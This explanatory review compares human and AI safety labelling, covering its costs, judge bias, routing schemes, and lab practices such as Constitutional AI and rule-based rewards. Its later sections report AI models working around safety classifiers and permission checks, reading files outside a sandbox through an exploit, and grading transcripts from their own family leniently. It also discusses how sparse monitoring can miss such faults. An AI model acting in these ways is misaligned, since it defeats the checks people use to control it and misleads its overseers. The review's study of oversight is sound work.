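The judge voted 32 times on every pair, with the answers in random order. For helpfulness, this came to about 3.4 million votes of nearly 390 output tokens each. Sampling those tokens accounted for $775 of the $1,053 labeling cost.

The last row gives the calculated cost of a synthetic pair with a single vote. On average, 92% of the votes on a helpfulness pair agreed with the majority, so one vote would usually have produced the same label. At one vote per pair, a human pair would have cost about 2,800 times as much as a synthetic one, instead of about 130 times. The extra votes reduce only the judge's random errors.

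Other judges are cheaper still. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares several AI judges on 5,003 decisions about how well answers met particular criteria. The two cheapest were Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. Jev made all the decisions for 6.3 cents, and Decider cost slightly less. Three low-priced LLM judges cost 29 to 325 times as much as Jev, and the most expensive model in the study cost about $62, or 1.2 cents per decision. Jev was significantly less accurate than the low-priced LLM judges in only 4 of 27 comparisons.

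At these prices, labels can cost less than the research that uses them. Banerjee and colleagues used about 9,650 GPU-hours in total, which would cost about $19,000 at $2 an hour. That is six times the cost of both synthetic datasets, although the older GPUs they used probably rent for less.

### Weaknesses in the comparison

An AI judge scored the results, and it might have similar biases to the AI judge that labelled the training data. To check the scoring judge, two of the researchers each labelled 50 comparisons per task. The judge agreed with them on 72% and 76% of the helpfulness comparisons, and on 78% and 66% of the summaries. The two researchers agreed with each other about as often, but with only 50 comparisons, each figure has a margin of error of about 12 points. A check this small also can't rule out that the judge favours models trained on synthetic data. The researchers compared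 the judge with a second AI judge on far more examples, but this would not reveal a bias that both judges have.

The judge's instructions may also have favoured models trained on synthetic data on summarisation, because they ranked format and conciseness above coverage and accuracy. Those models wrote 92 tokens on average, compared with 213 for models trained on human data. Length is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, since models trained on synthetic data also won on helpfulness, where the instructions did not mention conciseness.

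The experiment varied the answers as well as the labels. The synthetic answers came from a recent model, while the human preference data on summaries dates from 2020 and covers summaries from that time. SFT trains the model to imitate the preferred answers, so some of the advantage of synthetic data may come from better writing. The paper is also inconsistent about Anthropic's helpfulness data, one of its human sources. The main text lists it as a training source, but an appendix describes it as used only for evaluation and as a template.

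The $1.30 price comes from a single 2022 project where Anthropic paid crowd workers at least $60,000 to try to provoke models into harmful answers. The conclusions hold at any price from $1.00 to $1.60. At Lambert's $5–20 per label, human data would look even worse, unless the higher price also bought better judgement. The study can't be used to test this because none of its human data came from experts, and neither of its tasks tests safety.

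### Earlier comparisons

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) avoided two of these problems in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* by changing only the labels in existing preference datasets and having people judge the final models. A large Google model supplied the AI labels for training a much smaller one. Evaluators preferred the resulting model to an SFT model 71% of the time on summaries and 63% on helpful dialogue, compared with 73% and 64% when the labels came from humans. Neither difference between human and AI labels was statistically significant.

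The researchers used equal numbers of human and AI labels rather than equal budgets. They estimated that AI labels were more than ten times cheaper, so AI labels would have had an advantage at equal cost. Combining the two kinds of feedback was no better than using human feedback alone.

AI labels did better on harmlessness. Evaluators rated 88% of answers harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% after SFT alone. This is evidence about safety, but only about harm that a reader can recognise in a single reply.

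Before AI labels became common, developers faced a similar choice between buying human labels and using a large model to teach a small one. *Distill or Annotate?* (Kang, Xu and Ritter, 2023) compared the two at equal cost on six language tasks, with human labels at 13 to 37 cents each. Both approaches started with some human labels. On a fact-checking task that started with 5,000, spending $101 on computing raised the small model's accuracy to 74.2%, while reaching 74.0% with more human labels cost $1,032. Spending nearly $13,000 on human labels raised accuracy to 76.9%. As in the later study, the machine-made data gave quick gains, but a much larger human budget did better on some tasks.

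Together, these results make a good case for AI labels when the budget is small and an ordinary reader can judge the answers. Lee and colleagues' human evaluations are the most important evidence, because they make it unlikely that the advantage appears only when AI models do the judging.

### A few accurate labels or many weak ones

Crowd labels are often little better than AI labels, so comparing the two is a weak test of the value of careful judgement. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) compared correct labels with weak ones produced by a small model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer yes-or-no versions of standard language tests, first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones. They assumed that a correct label cost $1 and a weak one 10 cents.

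| Budget | Accuracy with the best mix | Weak labels in the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Buying only weak labels worked best on small budgets, buying only correct labels worked best on large ones, and a mixture worked best in between. At $257, the best split was about half the money on each kind of label, and at $1,025 it was nearly all on correct ones.

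Mixing may have worked here because the expensive labels were true answers and came last in training. Banerjee and colleagues, by contrast, put both kinds of data into a single training run, and their human pairs were opinions of varying quality. A developer who adds careful labels to cheap ones may therefore need to give the careful labels a special role in training, such as being used last.

There is weak evidence that larger models need fewer correct labels. GPT-4o mini reached high accuracy on a general knowledge test after training on only 16 examples. If this holds more widely, a small number of expert labels could achieve more as models improve. But the method draws out knowledge the model already has, so it may not work for a fault the model can't recognise. The prices are also hypothetical, and Mallen and Belrose note that in the cases they care about, a good label would cost orders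 of magnitude more than $1.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

A developer can also have people label only the cases that AI labels probably get wrong. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) first trained a reward model on labels from GPT-4o. They then ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with each label. People labeled the pairs with weak or no agreement, because the AI labels there were more likely to be wrong. The researchers counted each human label several times in training, removed doubtful AI labels, and repeated the process.

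On Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, GPT-4o's labels matched human preferences 74.7% of the time. With human labels for 6% of the data, the reward model reached 89.6%. At Banerjee and colleagues' prices, labelling 100,000 pairs this way would cost about $8,800, compared with $130,000 using only human labels.

The allocation of the human labels mattered more than their number. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the final models to an SFT model.

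| Labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The targeted mix beat the full set of human labels, perhaps because the method filtered out noisy ones. But when the researchers repeated the process with no human labels, accuracy stayed at about 75%. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) needed more human data in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*. Their reward model learned from 15% of the human labels, then trained on its own confident judgements, and came close to the accuracy it would have had with all the human labels.

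All of this treats the original crowd labels as correct, so it can't show whether routing finds faults that the crowd missed. It also assumes that the reward model won't strongly agree with GPT-4o's mistakes. People checked fewer than 0.1% of the pairs where the reward model strongly agreed with GPT-4o. If GPT-4o consistently prefers a subtly harmful kind of answer, the reward model will learn that preference, and those pairs will look safe to skip.

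### Mistakes that AI judges share

Adding more AI judges would solve this problem if they made different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often they do. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation ρ, their verdicts carry about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5.

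The more accurate judges were less independent. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 92% of the time on a general set of preference tests, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, so paying for all three provides little more evidence than paying for one. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, their average accuracy fell to 71%, and a majority vote among them did slightly worse, at 68%. Some of those errors could be reasonable disagreements with the dataset's labels.

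Relying on Jev's confident verdicts doesn't solve the problem either. Rao and Callison-Burch collected 84 of Jev's most confident errors. The three low-priced LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts on these cases, compared with the 50% expected if errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies did so nearly as often. Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a system that used Jev's confident verdicts and sent the rest to an LLM judge. It often cut costs by more than half, but its accuracy never exceeded the best single judge's by more than 2.7 points.

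Some of Jev's confident errors are debatable. Where several people had rated the same answer, most of these errors were on cases where the raters had disagreed. The judges may also have lacked rating conventions that the human raters knew. Even so, sending only uncertain cases to people could miss such errors.

### Where experts disagree with AI judges

Some of the clearest comparisons between AI judges and experts come from medicine, where clinicians can review the same answers. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), AI judges were more lenient than clinicians, more often crediting chatbots with suitable caution when a question left out important facts. Accepting answers that at least two of four AI judges approved agreed with the stricter clinician no better than relying on the worst single judge. Requiring all four to approve roughly halved the lenient errors. The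 choice of judge also changed the rankings. GPT-5.5 came second for safety when it judged its own answers but near the bottom when other companies' models judged them.

AI judges can miss both errors and omissions in an answer. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) tested them on replies from mental health chatbots. They scored 0.169 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of faults a judge finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. Individual human annotators scored 0.536. A simpler statistical model, using features based on clinical knowledge, scored 0.717 for hallucinations and 0.637 for omissions. In this case, expert knowledge was useful for designing the detector as well as for labelling answers.

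Other AI judges are far too strict. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), an AI judge rated 44% of 120 medical answers unsafe, while a majority of physicians rated only 6.7% unsafe. The judge caught every answer that the physicians considered unsafe, but 85% of its warnings were false alarms. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared GPT-4o with clinicians on conversations about suicide risk. Their most common disagreement was that GPT-4o reported a high potential for harm where a clinician reported best practice.

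A developer can't correct for these differences with a fixed adjustment, because the direction of the bias depends on the judge and the task. Averaging several judges isn't reliable either. *aipsy-judge* (2026) found that judges disagreed systematically about psychological safety, so averaging does not cancel out their disagreements.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found that AI judges were more reliable on overt harm, such as violence, than on problems in financial advice. The harmlessness result from Lee and colleagues may therefore not hold for advice that sounds sensible but is wrong.

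Paying an expert's rate does not guarantee careful reviews. In the study of the overly strict judge, the researchers discarded one physician's second set of reviews. That physician had called 5.8% of answers unsafe in the first set and 87.8% in the second, with nearly identical explanations on 79 of 90 items.

AI judges miss some faults because they don't see the relevant evidence. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in the recorded actions of medical AI agents, producing 416 faulty records. Judges that saw only the final answer could not detect errors that left it unchanged, and they wrongly flagged 56% of the correct records. Judges did much better when they saw every step and the patient data. The benchmark's own scoring program accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. A combination of LLM judges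 and a rule-based program with access to the full patient record caught 97% of the planted errors. Before concluding that finding a fault requires an expert, a developer should check whether the AI judge had enough information to find it.

### People with AI assistants

AI can also help people judge instead of replacing them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), using 1,918 factual sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of crowd workers 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

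Giving the crowd workers the AI's search results and quotations raised it further, to 91.3%. Showing them the AI's verdict together with its reasoning or confidence did not help overall, because they followed the verdict when it was wrong. After the workers had more practice, the search results and quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them everything made them less accurate than they were alone. Jain and colleagues mention a similar limit in earlier work on CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that points out errors in code. It beat individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

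In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues extended these tests to tasks closer to safety work, such as spotting deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 crowd workers on 3,957 items. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%, but on 12.7% of items the people were right and Sonnet was wrong. Always following whichever was right would have raised accuracy to 78%.

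The researchers found no reliable way to choose whether a person or the AI should label each item. Across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models, even the best routing rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than using only people or only the AI, whichever was better. On deception tasks, two quite different routing methods missed many of the same cases in which people could have corrected the AI.

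AI assistance made people less useful as a check. When they saw three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons, their accuracy on questions Sonnet had got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Having Gemini divide up the task caused a similar fall. People also correctly judged 89.7% of the unsafe agent plans when working alone, but only 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of help.

These figures come from group comparisons rather than a fully controlled experiment, and the researchers chose tasks that both people and models find hard. Crowd workers paid $15 an hour might also rely on AI more than experts would. But total accuracy barely changed with assistance, so a developer who tracked only that number would not have noticed the loss. With assistance, the same staff could spend the same hours on oversight and catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

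### The price of testing careful review

None of these experiments trains one model with expert review and another with AI labels bought for the same sum, then counts the serious faults that remain in each. For subtle or high-stakes faults, that is the most important comparison.

Experts could review only a small sample. At the $150 an hour that Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid safety researchers, $13,000 buys about 87 hours, enough to review 260 outputs at 20 minutes each. A fault that appears in 1% of outputs would turn up in only two or three of these, too few to train on or to measure how well the experts detect it. The same money would buy 1.3 million AI labels at a cent each. These would cover thousands of outputs with the fault, though the AI judge might miss most of them.

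Planted faults would make the test practical, because the researchers would know which outputs were bad. Reviewing a set the size of Ghafouri's, plus an equal number of correct records, would take experts about 277 hours and cost roughly $42,000. Training small models on the resulting labels would add little to that cost. The total would be more than the cost of most alignment studies described earlier, but less than the smallest typical grant from the Alignment Project. The experts would also need time to read outputs in which nobody had planted anything, since a test built only from known faults can't show whether careful reading finds new ones.

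## What labs have done with human judgement as AI labels became cheap

Developers began moving safety labelling from people to models in 2022, without waiting for such an experiment. In their papers and system cards, they explain which tasks they took away from people, which they left with them, and why.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic used to pay crowd workers to compare pairs of answers and pick the more helpful one in some tasks and the more harmless one in others. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model make the harmlessness comparisons instead.

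The method starts with prompts that crowd workers wrote to draw harmful replies from a model. A model answers each prompt, criticises its own answer for harmful or illegal content, and rewrites it, often several times. SFT then trains the model on the rewritten answers. Next, the model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI judge chooses the one that better follows a written principle. Anthropic trained one reward model on both these AI labels and human labels for helpfulness.

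People therefore stopped comparing answers for harm, but they still compared them for helpfulness, wrote the attacks and evaluated the finished models. Researchers also wrote about ten principles, which they admit they chose in a "fairly ad hoc" way.

Bai and colleagues expected AI supervision to be more efficient, but they do not list the price of labels among their four motivations. They wanted to change the training objective without collecting new labels each time, and to replace tens of thousands of labels with a list that people could read. They also wanted to stop the model from being evasive, which it had learned to do because crowd workers rewarded evasive answers. Their broader aim was to use AI to help people supervise AI, so that people could concentrate on "a small amount of legible, focused, high-quality oversight". They warned, however, that automation could obscure how decisions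 are made.

The list also doesn't include sparing workers from harmful material. The method removed one source of exposure, but workers still had to provoke harmful replies and read them.

In tests, crowd workers preferred the model trained on AI harmlessness labels to models trained on human ones. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI labels. Anthropic told these workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, whereas the workers who produced the older labels had rewarded evasion. Human labelers with better instructions might also have produced better labels.

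### OpenAI's rules and specifications

OpenAI went further by giving its AI judge detailed rules. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke the company's safety policy into simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgemental". An LLM judge estimates the probability that each statement is true of an answer. The reward during training is then

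reward model's score + *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + …,

where each *φ* is a probability from the judge and each *w* is a weight. The weights come from automatically generated examples that already have a known ranking.

For comparison, the researchers also trained a model on human safety labels. Annotators with several months' experience of similar work rated about 27,000 answers, four for each of about 6,700 conversations. The rule-based method needed human labels for only 518 answers. The researchers labelled these themselves and used the labels to refine the judge's instructions. People also wrote the policy and sorted the test prompts.

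Mu and colleagues give cost and time as reasons, but also describe problems with consistency. Annotators fell back on personal judgement when instructions were vague. Some preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not help users elsewhere. Fixing such a problem or making any change in policy could mean relabelling the data.

The researchers then judged the finished models' answers without knowing which model had written them.

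| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rule-trained model scored higher than the model trained on human labels on OpenAI's combined measure, 97.1 to 91.7, but that measure gives equal weight to harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. A developer more worried about harmful answers could prefer the human labels. On unsafe prompts from real users, three automated checks flagged 4–5% of the rule-trained model's answers, compared with 0.2–1.2% for the model trained on human labels.

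The excessive refusals came from a gap in the dataset as well as from poor human judgement. In the first run with human labels, the model refused every safe request in the test set because the data contained too few examples of bad refusals. The researchers had to fix the dataset before they could make the comparison.

OpenAI says in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it has used these rewards since the launch of GPT-4. It acknowledges that moving safety checks to AI "can reduce human oversight of AI safety" and advises researchers to consider combining the rules with human feedback.

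OpenAI's reasoning models needed still fewer human labels. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how a model receives the relevant safety policy with each prompt, reasons about it and answers. A reward model that is also given the policy filters the reasoning and answers. OpenAI then removes the policy text from the prompts and uses the remaining examples for SFT, so the model learns to recall the policy without being shown it. The same reward model then scores new answers during reinforcement learning.

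People write the policies but don't label the reasoning or the answers. OpenAI explains that relying on human labels made safety training hard to scale, and that models learn a policy inefficiently when they have to infer it from examples. But if the reward model consistently misapplies a policy, the error will affect both training stages, and there are no human labels on the training answers to reveal it.

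### NVIDIA's synthetic data

According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), over 98% of the data for SFT and preference training was synthetic, including data for ordinary helpfulness. Only about 20,000 examples had human annotations, which implies a total of more than a million. Models wrote most of the prompts and answers, and a reward model ranked the answers. NVIDIA used synthetic data because human data takes a lot of time and money to collect.

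Half of the human examples went into training that reward model. People scored answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but not for safety. The reward model still got 91.5% on the safety part of RewardBench, a test of reward models, which suggests that general judgements of quality carry over to many of its safety cases.

| Method | Human task removed | Human work that remained | Main reasons |
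|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Comparing answers for harm | Helpfulness labels, attacks, principles, final evaluation | Faster changes, transparency, less evasion |
| Rule-based rewards | Rating about 27,000 answers | 518 labelled answers, policy, test prompts, final evaluation | Cost, speed, consistency |
| Deliberative alignment | Writing or labelling safety answers | Policy | Scale, more efficient learning |
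| Nemotron-4 | Over 98% of examples | About 20,000 examples | Cost, speed |

### Who labels safety data in 2026

Developers now disclose less about this than they did in those papers. In the Interconnects conversation about current recipes, Lambert says developers have mostly stopped using human-written answers for SFT. He thinks they probably still use some human preference data, but that synthetic data plays a much bigger role.

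The 2026 technical reports discussed earlier partly support him: models wrote NVIDIA's safety answers, while Microsoft AI still bought human preferences.

Recent research removes people from even more of the process. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a model writes structured documents about safety prompts, then reasons about them and answers. A second model, Qwen3-32B, selects which results to keep for training. Each prompt comes with a safety label and a reference answer, so human judgement can enter the data only through those or through the instructions.

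Anthropic's disclosures leave open whether people or models supplied the preference data used to train Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a form filled in for the model under EU rules, confirms that training used both preference data and synthetic data, but it has no heading for labelling. Some human feedback also comes from outside the labelling industry, since Anthropic may train on conversations that users rate thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

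The wording in Anthropic's system cards has changed too. The Claude 4 card, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, listed data from "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the training sources. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 instead lists public information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. This is weak evidence of a change in practice, because "private datasets" could include contractors' work, and the new card has a separate section on crowd workers. That section gives no headcount, hours or pay.

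### From rating answers to writing criteria

The work has changed more clearly outside the labs. *Feeding the machine*, a late 2025 feature in The Verge, explains that ratings of chatbot answers were a crude signal because models learned tricks such as complimenting the user's question. AI companies responded by paying thousands of lawyers, consultants and other professionals to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for good work. One OpenAI rubric, for a question about an unresponsive neighbour, rewards a model for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and includes 16 other criteria.

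People often spend ten hours or more writing a single rubric, and labs order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics per training run, according to The Verge's sources in the data industry. At ten hours each, 50,000 rubrics would take half a million hours, or about a year's work for 250 people. An LLM judge can apply each rubric to any number of answers, so cheap AI labels make it more worthwhile to pay people to decide what the judge should look for.

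Some annotators still rate chatbot conversations, while others write rubrics. 凤凰网's Chinese article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes a former content marketer, given the pseudonym Katya, who did both. On her first project for Mercor, hundreds of people wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria, spending several hours on each task. Mercor cancelled the project within days. Her next job was to rate real chatbot conversations for tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions, much as annotators did before rubrics became common.

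Katya had little basis for careful oversight on either project, because nobody told her which company's model she was training or what the first project was for. She could check an answer against a list, but would have struggled to recognise a fault that depended on how people would use the model. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity on data workers in the United States, lists unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure, inadequate training and a lack of mental health protection among the problems these workers face.

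Some companies have cut general annotators while hiring specialists. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that xAI had laid off about 500 people, roughly a third of its annotation team. The company told staff it was scaling back general "AI tutor" roles in favour of specialists. It also announced that it would expand its specialist team tenfold, in fields including science, finance, medicine and safety.

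The same month, WIRED reported that GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, had laid off more than 200 people who evaluated and improved Google's AI products. The layoffs came during a dispute over pay and working conditions. Some raters feared that their ratings were training an AI system to replace them. Google responded that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors employed the raters and were responsible for their working conditions.

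xAI announced a shift from one kind of human labour to another. Workers at GlobalLogic fear that AI itself will replace them, but the labour dispute could instead explain the layoffs. We can't tell from either case how many ratings a model took over.

By October 2026, about 30,000 professionals were working through Mercor each week, by the company's count. Many of them write criteria or design tasks. There is less evidence that contractors have moved into checking AI judges. In the cases companies describe, their own staff do much of this checking. For example, OpenAI's researchers labelled 518 answers to test and refine their judge.

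### How much of the remaining work concerns safety

The vendors in The Verge's feature say demand is highest in fields where the work is both valuable and easy to verify, with software engineering first, followed by finance and consulting. Some of the resulting data may improve safety, since a rubric for medical advice can penalise dangerous answers. But most of it appears to make models more useful at work, and no lab reports what share of its human data budget goes to safety.

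The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives a few amounts for safety testing.

| Work | Amount disclosed |
|---|---|
| Expert review for the alignment assessment | Hundreds of transcripts; "many person-days" for the whole investigation |
| New test of help with influence operations | 16 scenarios, each producing 10 conversations |
| Attacks on cyber safeguards by Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests |
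| Attacks on cyber safeguards by 10a Labs | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts |
| Safety work by crowd workers | None |

These amounts are small. At $150 an hour, the rate for safety researchers in an earlier study, Trajectory Labs' 74 hours would cost about $11,000. However, the table omits some of Anthropic's human oversight, including the work of staff who write policies, investigate incidents and run other tests, and that of outside evaluators such as METR.

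In tests of multi-turn conversations, Anthropic's policy experts write a description of a simulated user, including the user's aims and tactics. Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user, and the experts later review transcripts in each policy area. In these reviews, they noticed that Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier, a pattern that a single score for the whole conversation would not have explained.

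The alignment assessment relied even more heavily on automation. Anthropic generated tens of thousands of test transcripts, and experts read hundreds of them, about one in every hundred. This could be a sensible use of their time, because reading at random is unlikely to turn up rare faults. Anthropic's monitoring found the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. An expert who read 500 completions at random would have less than a 5% chance of seeing such a case. Models can screen far more text and pass suspicious cases to people.

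This arrangement depends on the AI reviewers identifying the right cases. One reason for concern, reported in the system card, is that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. Anthropic also acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its own tests, caught several recent incidents. In one, a partner found that Fable 5.1 had read files outside its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. The partner then found that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same exploit.

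Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, makes a stronger criticism of the process for an earlier model. He argues that most of that model's system card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision, and that outside testers had only days to work. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 check a draft of the newer card's alignment section against internal discussions. The review found the draft accurate but noted some omissions. This review supplemented outside testing, but a related model may share the blind spots of the model being assessed.

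### Human labels that come from AI

Some of the labels that labs still collect from people may be produced with language models. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33–46% of crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had used a language model for a summarising task. In a later study with colleagues, they estimated the rate at about 30% when workers were given no instructions about using AI. Asking workers not to use it and making it harder to copy text cut the rate by about half.

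Those rates are old, and models have improved since then. The rates also come from a task in which workers had to write. A worker who only picks the better of two answers saves less time by asking a model, while an expert who spends ten hours on a rubric could save a lot. AI help is also harder to detect in a rating than in a paragraph of text. We therefore can't infer from these rates how many of Mercor's experts use AI.

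Even a moderate rate would make human labels less useful for correcting an AI judge. In the earlier example, a judge flagged 15% of a sample and people flagged 9%, which lowered the overall estimate from 14% to 8%. If 30% of the human labels were copies of the judge's verdicts, people would appear to flag 10.8%. The measured difference would shrink from 6 points to 4.2, and the corrected estimate would be 9.8%.

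Some AI assistance is harmless, such as when an annotator uses a model to find a source or check a calculation. But a developer that pays for an independent human opinion needs to know whether it is getting one.

### Have AI labels displaced careful oversight?

Spending on human data has grown even as AI labels became cheap, which suggests that AI labels haven't simply replaced people. Investors and industry insiders told The Verge that labs would spend over $10 billion on training data in 2025. That estimate is rough and far above the combined revenue reported for the largest vendors, but vendors' revenue has risen too. Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, told The Verge that labs keep buying older kinds of data along with new ones, and that the two are almost complementary. Chen sells both, but his account fits Katya's two projects.

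Anthropic and OpenAI do both describe a narrower displacement, in which models took over safety judgements that annotators used to make. Many of these were routine comparisons, and the annotators had sometimes rewarded evasive or unhelpful answers, so replacing these labels didn't necessarily reduce careful oversight.

We don't know whether slow, expert review of safety has grown or shrunk. More spending on rubrics for finance or software isn't evidence that it has grown, and "many person-days" for one model can't establish a trend without comparable figures for earlier models. A useful record would give the hours experts spent reading outputs before each release, how they chose what to read, and how many serious faults they found that automated review had missed.

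The changes so far may also be due to better models, not only cheaper labels. In Interconnects' review of post-training in early 2025, Lambert recalls that, in his experience, AI feedback became workable only with models at the level of GPT-4. OpenAI's results support this. The largest judge that Mu and colleagues tested was right 94% of the time, but the smallest was right only 44% of the time, too rarely for its labels to be worth buying at any price.

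The shift to tasks that a program can check also reduced the need for human raters, and reward models based on human preferences are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. This would have happened even if AI labels had stayed expensive. But it explains little about safety work, because for most sensitive requests, no program can check whether the model should answer.

The largest labs seem to use AI for safety labels more for speed and control than to save money. The human labels in OpenAI's comparison made up about 3% of the SFT data and 1% of the reward model's data. Even at $20 each, 27,000 ratings would have cost $540,000, about 0.01% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. Waiting for annotators to learn a new policy and relabel the data was probably the larger burden. Price may have mattered more at smaller developers.

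Ten thousand hours of careful expert review at $150 an hour would cost $1.5 million, or about 0.025% of what Anthropic probably spent on R&D compute in the first half of 2026. But Mowshowitz puts the time between releases at a month or two, and a lab would need about 60 qualified people working full time to finish the review in one month.
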